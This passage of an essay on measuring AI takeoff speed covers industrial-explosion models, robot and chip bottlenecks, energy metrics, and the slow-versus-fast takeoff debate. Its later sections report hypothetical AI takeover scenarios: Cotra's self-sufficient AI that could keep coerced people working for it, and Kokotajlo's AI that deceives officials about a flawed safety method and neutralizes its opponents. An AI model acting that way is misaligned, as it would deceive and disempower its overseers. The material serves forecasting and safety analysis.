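Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. The last row of the table uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save. If plants keep running today's hours, the formula gives growth of about 26% a year, which would fall short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth if measured output grew at the same pace. Binder expects competition to push saving up. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.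 But he admits there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy.

All these rates assume full automation. After sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, one reader objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder more or less agrees, since he describes the usual forecast of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen.

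### The years before the explosion

The US economy could not grow at its self-reproduction rate immediately after full automation, because it has many shops, houses and hospitals but few plants that make machine tools. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to reach that rate. Binder imagines a planner who directs all investment toward growth while keeping everyone's consumption at today's level.

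Machinery and metals, which start small, would double within months. Electricity and other utilities would take the longest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. With plants running day and night and no construction delays, utilities would double in 2.4 years and double again 1.4 years later. If they had grown at the self-reproduction rate from the start, they would have grown more than fivefold in those first 2.4 years.

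With a half-year delay on all new capital and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for their parts would save a few months at most.

Private investors could start an industrial explosion with a small share of GDP. In a simpler model, they put a fixed share of GDP into a separate sector of robots and factories, which reinvests everything it makes. The economy's total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP, roughly the share Americans now invest in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. Because the sector grows exponentially, investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years.

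These timelines treat full automation as happening all at once. Binder points out that the transition could take longer if investors react slowly, or less time if the economy shifts toward capital goods well before AI can do every job.

### Are chips the bottleneck?

A machine that only one company makes could delay everything else. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, argues that chip-making has many such bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the smallest features on chips, and each one takes months to assemble. A wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, can take months to go through thousands of steps. Engineers have to run real wafers through the process to find out what goes wrong, and have historically spent one to two years tuning it.

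The engineer concludes that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, production capacity for the most advanced chips would grow 17–18% a year instead of 14%. Capable humanoid robots would not change this, because machines already do nearly everything in chip factories except repairs.

Binder's calculations suggest the opposite. Data centers make up only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. Compute takes about ten days and machine tools about a month. But the tables show average spending by whole industries, so a shortage of one kind of mirror at one supplier wouldn't appear in them. Binder concedes that chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy or metals do.

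The two forecasts also cover different periods. The engineer's estimate, which the engineer calls a guess based on experience, covers the next two to three years. Building an advanced chip factory takes two to four years, so the estimate is weak evidence about the following decade.

Compute is growing 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's figure, much faster than the 14% growth in factory capacity. The difference arises because AI chips have taken up a growing share of that capacity and each new generation of chips does more computation. The share cannot keep growing this way once AI chips use most of the capacity.

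Whether a shortage of chips would slow the start of an industrial explosion depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. In January 2026 the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill nearly 1.9 million eight-chip servers. On Binder's central estimate, those servers could replace about 240 million workers, far more than the explosion would need in its early years. If matching a person took a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would replace only 2.4 million workers, and chip-making would be a bottleneck from the start.

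### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up before robots can do everything. In their first stage, AI directs human workers through earpieces and cameras. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, running companies as well as the top ones would triple output, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. The top companies probably owe part of their lead to better workers, so multiplying these factors may count the same advantage twice. In any case, output would get this boost only once.

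In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. Besides their estimate from factory capital, Davidson and Hadshar make one from the time a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take about five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots every five months would require new factories within weeks. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labor in making the robots, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

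Doubling times would then shrink as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. At that rate, if the first three doublings of the robot stock took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would likely double after one to five doublings.

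The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the bottom up. Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to its maximum speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but animals don't have to make industrial equipment such as lithography machines to reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar present the whole analysis as a rough note.

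### How many robots people make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate current production for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

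The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to the future. Production started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want them for research or marketing, not for useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is better evidence, because customers use them for inspection and security.

Denain and Rivière also examined cases where demand for other complex goods suddenly jumped. US fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar increase, production of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots would double every 10–16 months.

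Gearboxes are the tightest limit on humanoid production. Each robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, which are gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If the world's current supply of reducers all went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times present humanoid production. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

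If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories throughout, and they exclude robots that build robots, so their forecast covers the period before the self-reproduction rate becomes relevant.

### AI that could do without people

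In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, mines and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but it isn't self-sufficient if the robots haven't been built and people still do all the repairs. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. Her interest is in AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, although it might seize power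 earlier and keep people working for it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. One reason is that the human hand's fine control and dense sense of touch are hard to match. Another is durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week is useless to most employers. Six years before the debate, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

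Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the textbooks and machines, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by trial and error. She believes today's robots are held back mostly by their "brains", which are improving quickly, and less by their bodies.

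Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs while people do the remainder, such as clearing a jam or crawling under a floor to connect a cable. Machines would then not be self-sufficient, but much of an industrial explosion might still be possible. Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short, because everyone whose job is automated can move to the remaining tasks. By the same arithmetic, a remaining 1% would allow 100-fold growth. However, those people would have to go where the work is, and Lee points out that a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody there.

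Cotra therefore wants to track how many people the AI population still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She argues that if the number fell to thousands, a small group of willing or coerced people could keep a hostile AI running. Lee doubts the number could fall that far before robots match people at nearly everything.

### Adding up unlike machines

Adding up different kinds of capital, such as presses, servers, bridges and trucks, requires prices. Suppose a company owns 100 presses worth $100,000 each and 1,000 servers worth $10,000 each, for a total of $20 million. A year later it has 110 presses at the same price and 3,000 servers, which now cost $3,000 each. The total is still $20 million, but the stock has grown 105% if both years are valued at the old prices, and 54% if both are valued at the new ones. Falling computer prices cause the same problem for real GDP,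 and chain-weighting is again only a compromise.

The choice of prices matters only when different kinds of capital grow at different rates. If the presses and the servers had both doubled, total capital would have doubled at any set of prices. In Binder's economy, every kind of capital grows at the same rate once the economy reaches its fastest-growing mix. Before then, machinery doubles in months while utilities take years, and those are the years a measure of takeoff speed most needs to cover.

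The self-reproduction rate depends much less on prices. Measuring steel in tons instead of dollars would leave it unchanged if each industry made only one product. Real industries make many, so the rate depends somewhat on how statisticians group products into industries. Using 71 broad industries instead of 398 lowers the central rate from 0.79 to 0.71. The rate describes how fast machines could multiply, so it cannot be used to track their actual growth.

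Counting machines avoids the need for prices but treats very different machines as equal. The robots in Denain and Rivière's table add up to about 50 million, most of them vacuum cleaners. If factories had made ten times as many humanoids, the total would have risen by only 0.3%. Counting only humanoids would help, but a new model might do three times the work of an old one and still count as one robot. Measuring capital by weight is no better, because the concrete in a data center weighs far more than the chips.

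Even a perfect measure of capital could diverge from output. American companies have replaced workers with machines for decades, which has raised the amount of capital per unit of output. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that this more than halved the self-reproduction rate between 1947 and 2017. A 1947 steel mill needed many workers but relatively little equipment, which would be an advantage if robots made labor cheap.

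Automation could push the ratio back down. Factories without people need no offices, and when the economy doubles every year, there is little reason to build machines that last 30 years. Binder estimates that such changes, together with older production methods that use less capital, would raise the self-reproduction rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. Running the same machines for more hours would lower the ratio further. The ratio could also rise, for example if companies filled data centers with servers and then waited a year for electricity.

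Physical capital tracks some important consequences of AI, including the ability to make weapons. It is hard to hide, and a single company can't easily change the total. But it would be slow to show a takeoff. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform mental work first, and an explosion in software could happen with almost no new machines. The official data are slow too. The United States carries out its detailed input-output survey every five years, and the latest published tables describe 2017. If capital doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold between surveys.

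Binder dates the doublings in his own model by the output of utilities rather than the capital stock, because every industry needs energy.

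## Energy use: a physical total that needs no prices

Energy is measured in units that never change. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a one-kilogram weight 10 centimeters, a watt is one joule per second, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's electricity, is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. If a country uses 1,000 TWh one year and 1,050 TWh the next, its use has grown 5%, regardless of which year's prices a statistician uses.

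People who distrust GDP also like energy as a measure because it limits what can physically happen. Lifting a ton of ore 100 meters takes at least 981,000 joules, however well designed the machine is. The limit on computing is much looser, which leaves far more room to reduce the energy it uses. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while an H100 chip uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. That is over 200 million times as much, although one calculation erases many bits.

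### The Kardashev scale

In 1964, the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy use. He wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilization would have to be for radio telescopes to detect it. In his ranking, a Type I civilization uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, a Type II about 4 × 10²⁶ (the output of its star) and a Type III about 4 × 10³⁷ (the output of its galaxy).

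Many people think humanity has yet to reach Type I, because later writers redefined it as using all the sunlight that strikes a planet. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, points out that Kardashev meant a level close to Earth's at the time, which the world has long since passed. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale, with 10¹⁶ watts as 1.0 and another 0.1 for each tenfold increase:

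K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. The world used about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in 2015, so K was 0.72. Ten times as much power would raise K only to 0.82, so the scale is far too coarse to measure an AI takeoff. Forecasters can use the growth rate of power use instead.

Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow 1% a year, and at that rate it would take 3,200 years to get from Type I to Type II. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, energy use would take 35 years to rise from its 2015 level to match all the sunlight reaching Earth, and under 120 years to match the whole output of the Sun. At the rate of Trammell's octopuses, it would reach the first of those levels in nine months. Physical activity on Earth can't grow that fast for long unless each unit of it needs less and less energy.

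Trammell recommends energy use for tracking how fast civilization uses up its resources. He adds that machines might fill the world before they invent a better generation of machines, in which case natural resources would limit growth before technology became very fast. Energy use would probably show this expansion. However, it counts a joule from oil the same as a joule from sunlight, although burning oil leaves less for later and sunlight that misses a solar panel is lost anyway. It also doesn't measure the use of materials such as copper.

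### Total energy or electricity

Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before anyone converts it, such as the heat in coal before a power station turns some of it into electricity. It covers all activity, including trucks and furnaces, while electricity is closer to what data centers use.

Electricity use is growing much faster than total energy use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects world electricity use to grow 3.6% a year to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts this at no less than 2.5 times the growth rate of total energy use, which must therefore be about 1.4% a year at most. At those rates, electricity use would double in about 20 years and total energy use in nearly 50.

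Much of the difference between growth in electricity use and growth in total energy use is unrelated to AI. Suppose a driver replaces a car that burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gasoline a year with an electric one that makes the same trips on 3,000 kilowatt-hours from solar panels. Electricity use rises by 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while total energy use falls by 7,000.

Total energy also depends on a convention. Nobody burns fuel in a solar panel, so statisticians have to decide how much primary energy its electricity represents. Under the physical content method, which the IEA uses, solar electricity counts as itself, while nuclear electricity counts as the heat from the reactor, about three times as much. Under the substitution method, both count as the fuel that a fossil-fuel plant would have burned to make the same electricity. With plants that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into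 electricity, the results are:

| Source of 100 TWh of electricity | Primary energy, physical content | Primary energy, substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 250 TWh | 250 TWh |
| Nuclear | 300 TWh | 250 TWh |
| Solar | 100 TWh | 250 TWh |

If statisticians used the physical content method, an AI boom that ran on nuclear power would therefore look three times as large as an identical one that ran on solar. The choice of method matters more each year. In 2025, solar panels contributed more than any other source to the growth of world energy supply for the first time, according to an IEA announcement reposted in Dodds (2026), *Global Energy Review 2026 Key findings*. Past energy totals don't change when prices do, but they can change when statisticians adopt a new convention. The US Energy Information Administration changed its method for solar and wind in 2023. Electricity figures avoid this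 problem.

### The whole world or only AI

World electricity use grew 3% in 2025, to 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives much faster growth for data centers, and faster still for those that focus on AI.

| Electricity used by | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
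| Everyone | 3% | 23 years |
| All data centers | 17% | 4.4 years |
| AI-focused data centers | 50% | 1.7 years |

Even an extreme boom would show up slowly in world electricity use, because data centers account for such a small part of it. Suppose their use doubled every year from its 2025 level of 485 TWh, and all other use grew 3% a year. World electricity use would grow 4.6% in the first year, 6.1% in the second and 8.9% in the third. Its annual growth would not pass 30% until the sixth year, when data centers would be using 64 times as much electricity as in 2025.

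Figures for AI's energy use alone would show the boom at once, but they are harder to get. Electricity companies meter their customers continuously, while AI companies publish little about their own use. The IEA tracks the construction of large AI sites by satellite and asks technology companies to disclose their use more systematically.

### Use or capacity

Capacity is the most power a site can draw, and use is the energy it draws over time. A site with one gigawatt of capacity would use 8.76 TWh if it ran at full power all year.

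News reports often give capacity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full capacity all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares that capacity with Britain's peak demand. Companies won't build all the data centers they have planned, but the report adds that in some of the main markets, the full set would need more power than the whole grid's current peak.

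Capacity can far exceed use even at finished sites. Owners fill data centers with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. The power that AI servers draw can also swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site making its own electricity from gas needs 30–70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would suggest. The same report finds that capacity at the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, or more than doubled each year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025. The two figures don't cover exactly the same sites or months, but a forecaster who treated them as interchangeable would estimate a takeoff about twice as fast from capacity as from electricity use.

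### From 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The implied growth rate from 2025 is:

(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 16% a year

At that rate, use doubles in a little under five years. The agency's earlier projection was 950 TWh, or 14% a year.

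The added 515 TWh equals 1.8% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Spread over five years, it would add about a third of a percentage point a year to the growth of world electricity use. Data centers would account for roughly a tenth of the growth to 2030, and their share of world use would rise from 1.7% to 3%.

These figures are not forecasts of energy use during a takeoff. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that the 1,000 TWh comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have announced. The IEA also thinks that shortages of chips, memory and grid equipment make much faster growth less likely before 2030, but that electricity use could rise further afterward if companies resolve those shortages. It expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about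 25% a year, half the 2025 growth rate.

### More thinking per joule

Data centers' total computation equals their energy use multiplied by their computation per joule. If computation grows by a factor c and computation per joule by a factor e, energy use grows by a factor c / e. Compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and AI-focused data centers' electricity use 1.5-fold. If both figures described the same machines, computation per joule would have grown about 1.7-fold a year.

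Better software lets AI do more useful work with the same energy, so growth in energy use understates growth in useful work. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, counting improvements in both hardware and software. After a tenfold fall, AI could do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind with 50% more electricity. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

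But the mix of tasks also changes. Making a video, reasoning through a problem or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose an AI service answers 1,000 simple queries a day, at one unit of energy each. A year later a simple query takes 0.1 units, but 10 of the 1,000 requests now go to agents, which use 1,000 times as much as a simple query. The total is 990 × 0.1 + 10 × 100 = 1,099 units. Energy use has risen about 10%, though the service's main work has changed from answering questions to carrying out jobs. The same rise could have come from 100 more simple queries a day at the old efficiency.

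### Grid delays and waste

A shortage of power can hold energy use down while AI improves. US developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power plants, but the IEA reports that only about a fifth of these projects have reached land clearing or construction. Flat electricity use might then reflect delays in getting transformers and permits more than the pace of AI progress. It would still be partly informative, because chips can't run without power. But companies can keep improving the software on the chips they can power, and energy use won't show that improvement.

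Waste has the opposite effect. Suppose a data center uses 150 megawatts, 100 for its servers and 50 for cooling. If the owner installs cooling that needs only 10, energy use falls by 27% with no change in computing. Nielsen points out that world energy use grows more in years with difficult winters, when people burn more fuel just to stay as warm as before.

### Growth without much more energy

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of real GDP. Energy use grows at roughly the growth rate of GDP minus the rate at which intensity falls. In rich countries, GDP has grown with little growth in energy use. The United States used about as much energy in 2023 as in 2000, although its real GDP grew by more than half. Its factories and appliances became more efficient, services took a larger share of the economy, and some manufacturing moved abroad, along with the energy it uses.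 Energy use therefore still rises more with GDP in the world as a whole than in rich countries.

Electricity use has been flat in some rich countries too. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that the European Union's electricity use won't return to its 2021 level before 2028. It projects that US use will grow by nearly 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, and data centers are a major reason.

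If world output keeps growing about 3% a year, total energy per unit of output will fall while electricity per unit of output rises. An analyst could use the fall to argue that growth is becoming less dependent on energy, or the rise to argue that it is becoming more dependent.

The IEA estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because most of that growth would be in office-type services in rich countries, which need relatively little energy. AI could also save energy equal to 3% of the world's final consumption by then, mainly if companies adopt existing uses, so the net effect might be close to zero. The estimate assumes that AI makes people more productive task by task, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which machines build more machines.

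In the more extreme case where AI drives explosive growth, Davidson expects large rises in both energy use and energy efficiency, though he says he hasn't looked into this in depth. The extra energy might come from covering deserts with solar panels. Efficiency might improve because AI workers need less energy than people to provide the same service, because technology advances quickly, or because people want new products that use very little energy, such as virtual realities. The saving from AI workers may be smaller than it looks, since people who lose office jobs still need to heat their homes.

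Improvements in energy efficiency probably wouldn't hide explosive growth for long. If output grows 30% a year and energy per unit of output falls 10%, energy use still grows 17%. Energy use would stay flat only if energy per unit of output fell 23% a year, more than ten times as fast as it does now. That could happen if most of the growth were in software and virtual goods, but it would be very unlikely if the growth were in steel and houses. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, includes energy among its signs of transformation because the lab's researchers expect rapid growth in machines to need a lot of it, even if AI becomes much more efficient.

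### Which takeoff energy would miss

Energy use would be least informative about a takeoff driven by software. Software might become thousands of times more efficient within a year while the chips running it drew no more power. Data centers' electricity use might grow 16% that year, as the IEA projects, while AI went from matching its researchers to far surpassing them.

An industrial explosion would show clearly in the energy figures, but late. In Binder's model, utilities take at least 2.4 years to double after full automation, far longer than machinery takes. Doubling in 2.4 years still means growing about 33% a year, roughly ten times the present rate for electricity. But by the end of that first doubling, AI able to do every job would have existed for more than two years.

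## How the choice of measure changes the slow-versus-fast dispute

People could lose control of AI before a measure that lags by two years shows any change. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it, or it could come years earlier if weaker AI has already sent things off course. Kokotajlo doesn't mean a literal day, because he expects people to lose their influence gradually.

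### Why output might accelerate too late

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. Each requires certain abilities and then time for them to take effect. Kokotajlo sees no particular reason for the abilities or the delays to be the same for both, so growth could accelerate years before or after the point of no return. He compares forecasting AI from output trends to forecasting fossil fuel use by extrapolating the world's temperature.

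He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. New abilities usually appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run can't replace office workers, but it might be worth the money as the hidden strategist of a political faction. Accelerating the world economy also takes time, because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Wars can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

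An AI with bad goals might not need a war. If its developers used a defective safety method, the AI would only have to help convince officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would already be saying. People could also do the damage themselves, for example if a company that dismisses the risks used its AI to win the public argument, or if rival superpowers kept their best systems secret and off the market. Research tools might also improve so quickly that dangerous AI arrived while earlier inventions were still spreading through the economy.

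Kokotajlo says these possibilities don't prove that the point of no return will come first, but he calls that order "reasonably likely". Davidson later estimated something similar, giving a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it becomes able to disempower humanity. If $3 trillion, about 3% of world output, built up over three years, it would raise growth by about one percentage point a year, which people could easily mistake for an ordinary boom.

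Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet in Roodman's data, world output in 1700 was roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo thinks much of the world had passed a point of no return by 1700, because European dominance would have been far harder to prevent then than in 1500.

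A reader objected that growth was already unusual by then, at least in Europe. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading country's GDP is a better guide than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought. The example still shows that power can shift enormously while world output barely changes, but it is much weaker evidence that there was no sign of the shift beforehand in the conquerors' own economies.

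### Five conditions for a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposes calling a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** AI systems cause smaller failures that people can learn from before any catastrophic one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the important AI systems differ from each other, and are not all adapted from the same model.
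- **Risk awareness:** many more people are worried about AI, and much more worried than before.
- **Multipolarity:** many projects are making progress, so no small group is far ahead.
- **Craziness:** new technologies and other rapid changes have already made the world strange.

He then describes two futures in which these conditions and Christiano's definition (a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling) give opposite answers.

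In one scenario, companies invent profitable AI products years before anyone builds an AI that could take over, but the products take several years to spread. By the time the dangerous AI exists, everyone is alarmed, there have been plenty of warnings and many different projects are competing. The dangerous AI needs less time to neutralize its opponents than the products need to transform the economy, so the point of no return comes before growth picks up. AI then improves so fast that output growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of growth near 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions and fast by Christiano's rule.

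In the other future, a government takes over the country's large computing centers and works with a leading company to build one huge AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking and is bad at handling objects, but it is very good at science and at predicting people. These skills let it neutralize its opponents quickly. Its cost, shortages of computing power and leftover safety restrictions then slow its effect on the economy, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's rule, although one project was far ahead and people had little time to react.

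The five conditions describe how well prepared the world is and do not measure speed, since a takeoff that lasted six months could meet all five. They are also vague, whereas anyone can look up GDP. Kokotajlo replies that it is better to work on making the right definition precise than to settle for a precise definition of the wrong thing. The conditions could also point in different directions, for example if there were many warnings but only one leading project. Kokotajlo considers it a bonus that his definition makes people ask about such mixtures, and this does make it a useful checklist.

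Another objection is that profitable uses of AI should come before the point of no return, so a forecaster could track the value of AI companies. Kokotajlo agrees that this measure would be significantly better than GDP. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they can rise years before output does, but they can also fall when nothing about AI has changed.

The last objection Kokotajlo lists is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some acceleration in growth should come before a disaster. He answers that accelerating growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of people's tasks, and that these could easily include the tasks needed for at least one route to disaster. The 30% is his guess. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model makes his answer more plausible, because in it AI can take over a large share of tasks with only a modest effect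 on output.

### A takeoff in which output never doubles

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in writing about Christiano's essay, including his decision to define slow takeoff by doublings of output. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at something like 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. This scenario is therefore a fast takeoff if output includes what an AI makes for itself after everyone is dead. Otherwise output never doubles in a year, and the scenario is "no takeoff" in Barnett's terms.

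Yudkowsky expected steady growth mainly because he thought laws and institutions limit output more than a lack of good ideas does. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Perfect translation software would not let people work in countries that keep them out. In his view, an AI clever enough to get around all these barriers would already be clever enough to be extremely dangerous.

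He also argued that a slightly worse technology can have a far smaller effect. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 reduces a reaction to 0.005% of its starting size, while a factor of 1.001, in a nearly identical design, multiplies it by about 22,000. The reaction grows only if the factor is above 1, and AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold.

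Christiano replied that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and that it was unlikely that all countries would forbid this. He expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field and investment to reach trillions of dollars, so no small team could get far ahead by using a method everyone else had neglected. He argued that if the final system could transform itself in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would therefore have transformed itself first.

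Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet on takeoff speed. Christiano thought that world output would very likely grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like Christiano's forecast coming true if AI was clearly the cause and the economy was not just recovering from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the world ended. Christiano also realized that Yudkowsky expected someone to come out of nowhere with a hugely dangerous AI, but not with a hugely profitable one. This ruled out most of the economic tests they might have used.

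So far, AI revenue has grown more in the way Christiano described. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest month's revenue times 12) had risen about tenfold a year into the $10 billion range by early 2026. That is extremely fast, but it is a steady trend rather than a jump from nothing. It provides little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's main claim, which concerns a final step that has not happened.

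In a comment on the debate, Kokotajlo pointed out that Christiano's picture fits badly with early AGI. On that picture, if AGI arrived in 2030, world output should double in 2029, after doubling over 2025–28. If output grew about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow 37% in each of the next two years to complete the first doubling. By his account, Christiano and Cotra mostly took this as a reason to doubt that AGI would come so soon, while he took it as a reason to doubt that takeoff would be slow.

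Christiano now thinks very powerful AI could come much sooner than that. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. If that happened and output doubled in 2028, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition, because output would have grown only about 13% over the previous four years, assuming 3% growth a year.

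### One invented history, measured four ways

Kokotajlo's futures show that GDP can be a poor guide to safety. GDP can also indicate a different takeoff speed than the other measures do. The next table shows yearly growth in an invented takeoff.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Growth factor over years 2–5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 110% | 1.46 | Fast |
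| Capital | 3% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 60% | 100% | 2.25 | Slow |
| Energy use | 2% | 3% | 6% | 15% | 40% | 100% | 1.76 | Fast |

Capital here means machines and other equipment. It has to exclude houses and roads, because the whole capital stock is worth several years of output and could not grow 60% in a year when output grew 20%.

All three quantities first double within a year in year 6, so the four years to check are years 2 to 5. GDP grows by a factor of 1.04 × 1.06 × 1.10 × 1.20, or 1.46, over those years. That is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast when measured by GDP. It is slow when measured by the stock of machines, which more than doubles over the same four years.

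The measures differ even though nobody has made a mistake. In years 4 and 5, companies put a growing share of output into robots and factories, many of which are not yet running, so the number of machines rises before they have much effect on output. Energy use grows faster than output but more slowly than the number of machines, because construction and half-finished plants need power.

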